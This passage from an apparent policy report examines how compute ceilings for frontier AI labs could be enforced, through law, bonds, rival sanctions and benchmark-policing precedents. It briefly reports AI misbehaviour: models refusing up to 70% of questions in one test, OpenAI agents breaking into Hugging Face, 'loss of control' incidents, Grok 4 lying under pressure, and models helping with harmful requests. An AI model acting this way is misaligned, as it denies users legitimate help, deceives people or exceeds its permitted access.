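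New York's RAISE Act is similar. Amendments cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Rival labs can't sue under the Act because it gives private parties no right of action (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). Fisher Phillips also mentions a presidential order that authorises federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws, in the administration's view, hold back innovation, so labs may not want to rest a long-term agreement on state law alone.

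The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a lab with revenue of $50 billion. That is less than the $4.4 billion in the earlier example, but it would deter a breach worth up to about $675 million at the same audit accuracy.

The EU Act wouldn't automatically cover a private budget. But when the Commission is considering action over a serious risk from a lab's model, Article 93 lets the lab offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. These might include a compute ceiling. The article on fines refers to measures the Commission has requested, so it is less clear that a lab could be fined merely for breaking a commitment it had offered. The Commission must still take such commitments into account when it sets a fine.

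The FTC's power over deception covers almost any company that makes claims to the public. A false compute report would fit this power better than a broken promise, because a lab may have intended to keep its promise when it made it. OpenAI's 20% pledge, for instance, covered four years but had no yearly schedule, so nobody could say when it had become false. The FTC would also have to show that compute shares matter to consumers. Testimony from customers who chose a lab for its restraint would help.

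The FTC's first case against a company usually ends with an order about future conduct. The company faces fines if it violates the order, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 FTC order.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. He might therefore be reluctant to enforce a budget that the largest labs had designed for themselves.

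### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the closest thing to a joint commitment among the labs in 2026, carries no penalty. President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the arrangement.

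The Accord doesn't limit compute. The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* cover how a company controls its models and set no ceiling on how much it trains them. The Accord's outside auditors might still be useful for a later compute budget, although each company can choose its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. If six auditors used six different methods, they would struggle to determine which lab had used more of the budget.

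The sentence that introduces the Accord's four layers uses the words "believe" and "should". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever prove a breach of them. Its author negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. The criticism seems right about that sentence, but the Accord ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this".

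CFIUS could be a model for a stronger version. It negotiates terms with individual companies, and by law those terms must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for violating one of these agreements. A government could similarly negotiate compute ceilings with labs, but it would need statutory authority to do so, as CFIUS has for foreign investment.

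On 3 December the administration and the six companies added deadlines. CNA reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would implement its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

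The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Semafor still calls the Accord nonbinding, though Trump has described it as morally binding, and the White House announced no consequence for a missed deadline. A company that failed to hire an auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. If it falsely claimed to have hired one, it might also have to answer to the FTC.

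### Coordinated Pausing

"Coordinated Pausing" (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes an agreement with more definite obligations. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, which would then pause work on similar models. The developers would investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume only once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

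Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The last column of this table gives the consequences that would ordinarily follow from each legal form.

| Version | Why a lab pauses | What a lab risks if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Criticism |
| Agreement among labs | It has promised the other labs | A claim for breach of contract |
| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests every lab's models | A claim by the auditor, and a public finding against the lab |
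| Legal duty | A law requires it | The penalty in that law |

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers the shared auditor easier to defend under competition law than a direct agreement among the labs, though still legally risky. But separate contracts between each lab and the auditor would be hard to enforce. If a lab carried on through a pause, only the auditor would have a contract with it, and the auditor would have lost almost nothing. A court could therefore find a clear breach but award trivial damages. The contracts would need to include a bond or give the other labs a right to sue.

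A pause also differs from a sanction because the labs that stop may have done nothing wrong. A developer that finds a danger halts its own work along with everyone else's, so if pausing is voluntary, it has some reason not to look very hard. With a shared auditor, the developer no longer decides how hard to look.

For a compute budget, one auditor could read every lab's logs and apply the same conversion rates and definitions to each. Each lab's contract would state the sanction for each level of overuse.

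### An illustrative scale for a 20% ceiling

The following scale is an illustration with invented penalties. In this example, each lab has posted a $4.4 billion bond, and audit results have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Finding | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points over, within audit error | The excess comes off the next ceiling, one for one | 1 point over: next ceiling is 19% |
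| First clear breach, more than 2 points over | 2.5 times the excess, spread over two periods | 3 points over: ceiling is 16.25% for four weeks |
| Another clear breach within the next four audits | 5 times the excess, spread over four periods, and $200 million of the bond per point | 3 points over: ceiling is 16.25% for eight weeks, and the lab forfeits $600 million |
| Deliberate concealment | $1.1 billion of the bond per hidden point, on top of any deduction | 3 points hidden: the lab forfeits $3.3 billion |

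Without the adjustment in the first row, a lab could aim for 21% in every period and face no consequence after about five audits out of six. The adjustment is meant to prevent this, not to punish the lab. To be fair to honest labs, the auditor should also raise the next ceiling when a lab comes in slightly under the current one, so that random errors cancel out over time.

An honest lab at the ceiling can tolerate the roughly three false positives it would get in five years, since a penalty of 2.5 times the excess takes away somewhat more than 5 points of one period's compute each time. After a false positive, the chance that one of the next four audits also wrongly flags the lab is about 9%, so an honest lab would wrongly reach the third row only about once in 20 years. If the repeat period were a full year, that chance would be about 45%, and many honest labs would look like repeat offenders.

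A lab could space out its breaches to stay in the second row. It would still lose more compute than it gained if a breach raised its chance of a penalty by at least 40 percentage points.

The auditor can apply the first two rows by arithmetic. The others should go to an independent panel, which would hear the lab's side before any money was paid. For concealment, the panel would need proof that someone with authority knew the records were false. A mislabelled job wouldn't be enough by itself, but it would be if the panel also had a manager's instruction to mislabel it.

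The $1.1 billion per hidden point assumes, as before, that each point is worth $500 million to the lab and that the difference in detection is 45 percentage points. Those assumptions are weakest for concealment, since a lab that hides work on outside compute may expect a much lower chance of exposure. If that chance is 10% and there are no false positives, deterring a breach worth $2 billion would take $20 billion, more than four times the bond. Labs are unlikely to deposit that much, and might do better to pay large rewards to employees who report hidden compute. The rewards would raise the chance of exposure and so reduce the bond needed.

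## What can rival labs do to an offender on their own?

Labs that have agreed on a ceiling and an auditor, but not on bonds or fines, would have to punish an offender themselves. Suppose the auditor finds that one lab has used 22% of its compute for capabilities R&D when the ceiling is 20%. Without needing a court or the offender's consent, the other labs can accuse it in public, stop working with it on safety, refuse to sell to it, or exceed the ceiling themselves.

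### Public accusation

A rival can accuse the offender publicly by publishing the auditor's figure alongside the offender's promise, then leave customers, recruits, investors and politicians to react. An accusation is easy to make but may do the offender little harm. In the earlier example, a penalty had to be worth $4.4 billion to deter a breach worth $2 billion. For an accusation to have that effect, a lab with revenue of $50 billion would have to lose almost 9% of a year's sales over a two-point overrun that few of its customers would understand.

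The best recorded case began in July 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what dangers it found. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that xAI had published nothing about its safety tests, and called its handling of Grok "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

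xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about five weeks after Nolan's article. The missing information turned out to matter. xAI named biology as the area of highest concern and reported that Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts score 22%. The company was still publishing such documents the following spring, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared.

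The accusation may well have helped, but it's hard to say how much, because journalists were asking xAI the same questions, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler days before, and the EU's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Publishing a report also didn't mean that xAI had become much more careful. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised the risk framework released with the model card. Under that framework, xAI would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. A year later, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI fell from fourth to seventh in a safety ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

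Accusing a lab of exceeding a compute ceiling would be harder. Anyone could check that xAI had published no system card, but outsiders can't see how a lab divides its compute. The accusation would be only as convincing as the auditor's public finding. Rivals also have an obvious motive to exaggerate. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* quotes Barak as saying that he had been reluctant to post because he works for a competitor, and that "it's not about competition". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had "issues" with their own safety reporting. A lab with borderline projects might prefer not to draw attention to a rival's.

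### Withdrawing cooperation

Labs that work together on safety can suspend the offender from that work. They might stop sharing what they learn about security flaws, cancel joint tests, or end any special access the offender has to their models. The threat can deter the offender only if it benefits from the cooperation.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave some idea of those gains when they tested each other's models in 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work, which took place in June and early July. Each lab ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and each switched off some safety filters that would have interfered. They exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings.

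Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. They also reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were good at keeping to their developers' instructions but refused as many as 70% of the questions in a test for made-up answers. Both labs said they had learned about weaknesses in their own models.

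When two labs test each other's models, cancelling the tests is an awkward way to punish an offender. The lab that cancels loses its rival's tests of its own models, and it would know less about the offender's models when it had most reason to examine them. It could still test them as an ordinary customer, but with the safety filters on and subject to the offender's terms of service. Withholding a warning about a security flaw would be worse, because it makes an accident at the offender's lab more likely, and the harm may fall on everyone.

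Rival labs would do better to withdraw things that help the offender commercially and do little for safety, such as early access to a partner's new model. They could agree in advance to keep sharing urgent safety warnings, whatever else they suspend.

### Refusing to deal

Labs are also one another's customers, so one lab can cut off another's access to its models. Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had cut off OpenAI, whose engineers had been using Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that, shortly before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

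Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI over access to Claude was commercial. Crouse (2025) explains in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard industry practice. Anthropic did not accuse OpenAI of anything dangerous, and said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn most access from Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of compute.

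Still, the episode gives some idea of how refusing to deal would work after a budget breach. Anthropic acted on its own reading of a contract, without waiting for a court. It was short of compute and could presumably sell the freed capacity to someone else, so it probably lost little money by refusing. OpenAI called the decision disappointing but said it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return. It launched GPT-5 that same month. Losing one supplier of AI models is a nuisance for a lab that makes its own, and seems far too small a penalty to deter a breach worth billions. The offender would suffer more if all the other labs refused together, but a joint refusal carries serious legal risks.

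The two labs also kept the dispute apart from their work on safety. They published their test results on 27 August, less than four weeks after the cut-off. This suggests that labs can fight over customers without ending all other cooperation, but the testing had finished by early July, so it doesn't prove that they would have started a new round during a dispute. The disputes over Claude also don't show whether a lab would cut off a paying rival purely because that rival had endangered the public.

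### Matching the breach

The remaining option is for a lab to exceed the ceiling because a rival has done so. Adding a third lab to the two-lab example shows why this is so tempting. Each lab again earns 10 if everyone complies. A lab that exceeds the ceiling takes business worth 2 from each lab that complies, and every breach lowers each of the three labs' payoffs by 3 because they share the risk.

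| | Lab A (the offender) | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three comply** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **A exceeds the ceiling** | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| **B matches A** | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **C matches too** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When B matches A's breach, B gains 1 and A loses 5. The other sanctions burden the lab that imposes them, if only slightly, whereas matching benefits it. B's board doesn't have to be angry or public-spirited to approve it. Matching therefore avoids second-order free riding, because no lab wants to leave the punishing to others when it would gain by doing it itself.

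But C loses 5 as well, exactly as much as the offender, although it has done nothing wrong. C's best reply is to exceed the ceiling too. All three labs are then back in the race with 1 each, when they could have had 10. (A lab that thought the danger outweighed the extra business would refuse to match, and would go on losing customers.)

Matching a rival's breach is also hard to tell apart from cheating. A lab that already wanted more research compute would welcome the breach as an excuse, and it would use the extra chip-hours the same way whether or not it was punishing the rival.

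The *threat* of matching can still deter breaches if labs detect them quickly, as the calculations on ending an agreement showed. The labs could also limit the damage by matching only the size of the breach, and only for one period. For instance, if one lab is caught using 22%, every other lab might be free to use 22% for the next two weeks, before all return to 20%.

The details of such a rule matter a lot because audits contain errors. Suppose five labs all use exactly 20%, and audit results have a standard deviation of 1 point. If each lab may match the highest figure reported for any of the other four, it will move up to about 21% on average. The next audits will scatter around 21%, so the labs will move up to about 22%, and so on. After ten weeks they would be at roughly 25%, even though no lab had cheated. To prevent this, the labs would have to ignore small overruns and compare each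 audit with what the audited lab was allowed to use in that period, so that a lab matching another's increase would not set off a further round.

Labs have not yet had a shared compute ceiling, so there is only indirect evidence that they would match a rival's breach. Axios, citing the Future of Life Institute, reports that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments by July 2026. The companies may have been matching one another, or each may have given in to its own commercial pressures.

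### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some labs have written a form of matching into their own policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

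Such a clause works as a mild threat. A developer that skips safeguards to get ahead can expect a smaller advantage, because OpenAI may loosen its own. But OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are "comparable", and its test for overall risk becomes easier to pass once a rival has released something dangerous, because each additional dangerous system usually adds less risk than the one before. Labs could lower their safeguards one after another this way, each with a reasonable argument that its own change added little risk.

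Anthropic moved in a similar direction with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That is understandable for a company that expects a less careful rival to overtake it. But if every lab adopts the same condition, none will pause when the race is closest, because a lead of only a few weeks isn't significant.

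Labs can also reciprocate restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, Anthropic's conditions require several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same terms and be able to check on one another. The labs would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides.

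If all three labs in the table made this promise and could verify one another's compute, they could stay at 10 each, since the others would stop holding back as soon as they noticed a lab cheating. But they could equally stay at 1 each, with every lab truthfully saying that it was waiting for the others. Something like this may have happened in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

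A contract could take effect only once every lab on a fixed list has signed, so that no lab has to go first. The criterion "at or near the frontier" would be too vague for choosing the labs, because a reluctant lab could always point to one more competitor that should be included. A long list would also let any one of many companies block the agreement.

### A pledge that a rival copied

The clearest case of labs copying one another's restraint is their commitment to embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Anthropic made no threat, but refusing to match its promise would have been embarrassing for OpenAI, its main rival, especially since OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer.

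Both labs became more cautious when they had to settle the terms. Each had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because it feared leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic later softened its position, according to a person familiar with the talks, and largely kept its promise when it gave METR access by mid-October. It is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest.

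OpenAI has only partly carried out its pledge. It announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. METR will be able to set its own priorities, but only in examining one large training run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also noticed that the announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may go further.

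Peer pressure probably played a part, since Altman's pledge came so soon after Amodei's. The programme itself also had other causes. OpenAI had signed the Accord by then, and ITPro reports that California sued the company in the same week, with its attorney general alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The pledge was also unusually easy to copy. Evaluators take up some desks and staff time and may publish unwelcome findings, but they don't take chips away from research. A lab could satisfy the public with a weak version, too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if labs ignored their findings. A compute ceiling would restrict a lab far more and be harder to adopt in a weak form, so a good example alone would probably persuade fewer rivals.

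Anthropic also has no obvious way to hold OpenAI to the full pledge. It could cut the access it gives METR to the level that OpenAI allows, but this would not hurt OpenAI and would leave the public knowing less about both companies.

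## How have limits on testing been enforced among AI developers?

The people who run AI benchmarks have been policing developers for more than a decade, and they have handled offenders in very different ways.

### The best of many tries

Organisers limit submissions because a benchmark score is partly luck, and a developer that tests often can publish its luckiest score. Suppose a developer submits n equally good versions of a system, whose scores scatter around the same true score in a normal distribution (a bell curve). Measure each score in standard deviations from the true one. Let φ(x) be the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) the chance that a single try scores below x. The best of n independent tries is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The best score is therefore, on average,

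∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

| Number of tries | Average best score, in standard deviations above the true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

A simpler calculation confirms the size of the effect. A single try scores at least 1.5 standard deviations above the true score about 6.7% of the time. The chance that all ten tries fall below that mark is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so ten tries will produce at least one such score about half the time.

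Most of the gain from reporting the best of several scores comes from the first few extra tries, so only a very low limit would remove it. A developer allowed to submit twice a week still gets about 100 tries a year. Publishing the number of tries would help almost as much as limiting it, since readers could discount the best score.

A developer that uses each score to design its next submission can gain more than it would from luck alone. In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that a contestant with no real ability could climb a leaderboard by submitting random sets of answers, keeping those that scored above average, and combining them by majority vote. They proposed that leaderboards show a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best.

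### Baidu and ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its academic organisers kept the answers to the test images on their own server and allowed two submissions a week. On 2 June 2015, the organisers reported that the Chinese technology company Baidu had exceeded that limit (ImageNet, 2015). Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, when the limit allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these in five days in March.

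Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, which The Register (2015) compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Luck probably doesn't explain all of that lead. The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.066 percentage points. By chance, the best of 200 unrelated tries would score about 0.18 points too low, slightly less than Baidu's lead over Google. Versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, which leaves less room for luck. However, the organisers also pointed out that the team could have used the test results to choose which methods to develop further, and the effect of that is hard to calculate.

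The organisers wrote that they had noticed the irregularities on 14 May. But their first announcement, quoted in Zbigatron's *The Baidu and ImageNet Controversy*, described the matter as "brought to our attention", so somebody may have tipped them off. Once they knew, they notified the team within three days and gave their decision within eight. By then the extra submissions had been going on for more than five months, even though they all passed through the organisers' own server.

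The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The request covered all the contest's tasks, because they shared data and a new entry might build on what the team had already learned from the test. The organisers worded it as a request, though press reports called it a ban. The organisers had no contract with Baidu and no power to fine it, but they could presumably have refused its submissions.

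Baidu's team apologised for a "mistake" and added a note to its paper. After its own inquiry, the company blamed a team leader and dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist who had signed the apology. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team hadn't broken any rules. In *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, dswalter quotes him arguing that the rule used "you" and not "your team", so each of the paper's five authors could submit twice a week.

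On that reading, the team could have made about 240 submissions over the whole period, so its total of about 200 was allowed. The burst in March still broke the rule, because five people could make at most 20 submissions in five days, even if those days fell in two different weeks. Five people also wouldn't have needed 30 accounts. But the organisers could have ruled out his argument by adding one word to the rule. A compute budget would need to define the lab with similar care, since a lab might otherwise run extra research through a subsidiary or a contractor.

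### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names, with no obligation to publish the scores. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10, and no academic lab had any.

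Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this helped, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They write in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. By the table above, the standard deviation among versions would have to be 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected even that to disappear as new votes came in. Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only advantage. With 3,000 votes for each version, a score has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

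If one version of a model really pleases voters more than the others, the developer gains by picking it, and further votes won't remove the gain. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It is also close to what worried the ImageNet organisers, who didn't want anyone using a test to choose methods that the same test would later rank.

In a small experiment on the live leaderboard, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena answered, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. But a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

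Private testing also leaves fewer votes for other developers, while each version tested gives its owner more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate test, they trained a model on different mixes of data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

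Meta doesn't seem to have broken any rule by testing 27 versions. Singh and colleagues call the practice an unstated policy that only a few favoured developers knew about. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for. Both accounts may be partly right. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests that the old policy was unclear on this point.

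The accusers had an interest in the outcome. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticised, and they began to investigate after noticing that Arena was showing Cohere's model less often than others. They disclosed this. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Arena did criticize Meta for how it entered Llama 4 on the leaderboard. The version Meta entered was a custom one, tuned to please human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the version Meta had released to the public, and promised stricter rules, but it didn't exclude Meta.

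Arena's rules have since become clearer, but they still don't limit how many versions a developer may test privately. Under its policy dated 30 April (Arena, 2026), developers may test multiple versions before release, subject to capacity, and may withdraw them. If a developer releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A model that enters the leaderboard shortly before its public release must be identical to the released version, or Arena removes it until it can test that version. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban hiding scores and to set a public limit of perhaps three private versions at a time, but Arena has done neither. New votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, but a developer can still keep the extra data and choose the version that voters like best.

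### Review by competitors at MLPerf

The clearest example in AI of competitors enforcing rules on one another is MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast hardware and software can train and run AI models. Its rules cover how companies test rather than how often. Chip makers, cloud companies and others submit results to MLCommons, the industry body that runs MLPerf. Everyone in the "closed" division has to run the same models so that their systems can be compared fairly, while the "open" division allows more changes.

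Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, all companies submit their results and code by the same deadline, before they can see anyone else's. They then have a week to inspect one another's work, and each must review at least one other submission. A company that finds a problem files an objection under its own name, citing the lines of code and the rule they break. Other companies can add their names, and the objection lapses if every company on it withdraws its name.

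A committee with a representative from every submitter considers the objections in the second week. It tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If it can't, each submitting company, including the one accused, gets one vote in an open ballot, and a simple majority decides. Officials who haven't submitted anything vote only to break a tie. If none of them is able and willing to, a random number generator breaks it. According to the rules, this arrangement is a "balance of interests", since competitors are bound to sit on the committee.

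A company that loses a dispute over its submission has until the following week to correct it. If the committee rejects the correction, it can ask the company to move the result to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may waive an error that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't change the ranking. Excluding a deceptive submission requires a two-thirds vote. Most companies that break the rules therefore lose a result or have to report a slower one, and they can submit again in the next round.

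Competitors vote on one another's MLPerf results before publication, but they don't vote on complaints about published results, at least in the early stages. Any member can object if a published result broke the rules and correcting it would lower its performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint and, if they accept it, appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

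The best figures on how often reviewers find problems come from the first round of MLPerf's inference tests, which measure how fast systems run trained models. According to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released 166. About one result in 13 was therefore never released, and companies presumably corrected many of the other problems. Some submissions missed the required accuracy or speed, and in others the submitters had misread the rules. Software found many of the issues, so only about three engineers had to check the rest.

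These figures don't show how many issues competitors raised, and competitors may have been much less important than the software in finding them. MLPerf keeps objections and votes confidential and deletes the private records of each round, so outsiders can't check whether companies vote against their closest rivals. The committee's decisions also set no precedents. This lets companies settle a dispute pragmatically, but two companies could be treated differently for the same mistake in different rounds.

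MLCommons has heavier penalties for companies that misuse results in advertising. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require an offender to take down the material within three business days of hearing about the problem. MLCommons can also issue a public statement, bar the company from submitting again, or permanently mark its results as non-compliant if it keeps offending. MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark, which gives it some legal power over companies that ignore it.

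The MLPerf tests for phones rely on auditors instead. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes how auditors install a company's software on a factory-reset phone and rerun the test. The company's result is valid if the auditors' result is within 5% of it. An auditor couldn't check a compute budget this way, because nobody can rerun a lab's last two weeks of research to see what the chips were doing.

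MLPerf's review by competitors also depends on openness, since every submitter can read the others' code before publication and the public can read it afterwards. Labs might accept that for a benchmark entry, but they would probably not show rivals their research logs. Rivals could more easily debate an auditor's general rulings, such as whether a certain kind of project counts as capabilities R&D, without seeing the underlying records.

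### Scarce evaluator time

Only a few outside evaluators can test a lab's models for dangerous capabilities. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may measure new models late or skip them. METR's list of evaluations done with a lab's cooperation has eight entries for individual models or pairs of models between January 2025 and September 2026. Six cover OpenAI models and three cover Anthropic models, including one that covers both. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR has worked with Google and Meta on other assessments. The list doesn't explain this imbalance, which could reflect METR's choices or the labs' willingness to give access.

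METR accepts no payment for this work, but labs give it free use of their models. METR (2026) reported in August that it had failed to notice a large amount of illicit use of its access, partly because it wasn't paying and so had no natural spending ceiling. It also had no way to limit that kind of access, and its staff were used to heavy traffic from large evaluations. An evaluator that doesn't track its own use closely would struggle to count that use against each lab's budget.

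The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is much larger. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before release. In about two years, it tested more than 30 models, or roughly 15 a year. It may need more staff and compute per model in future. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

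Labs also affect how much evaluators can do with their time by deciding what access and information to give them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The terms vary even for the same evaluator. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI had required approval of its published post (METR, 2026).

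Terms were looser in a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. No company could veto the final report, though each could redact its own non-public information or leave the pilot without any announcement. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with the companies influenced its judgement. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. An evaluator in that position would find it awkward to punish a lab for taking more than its share.

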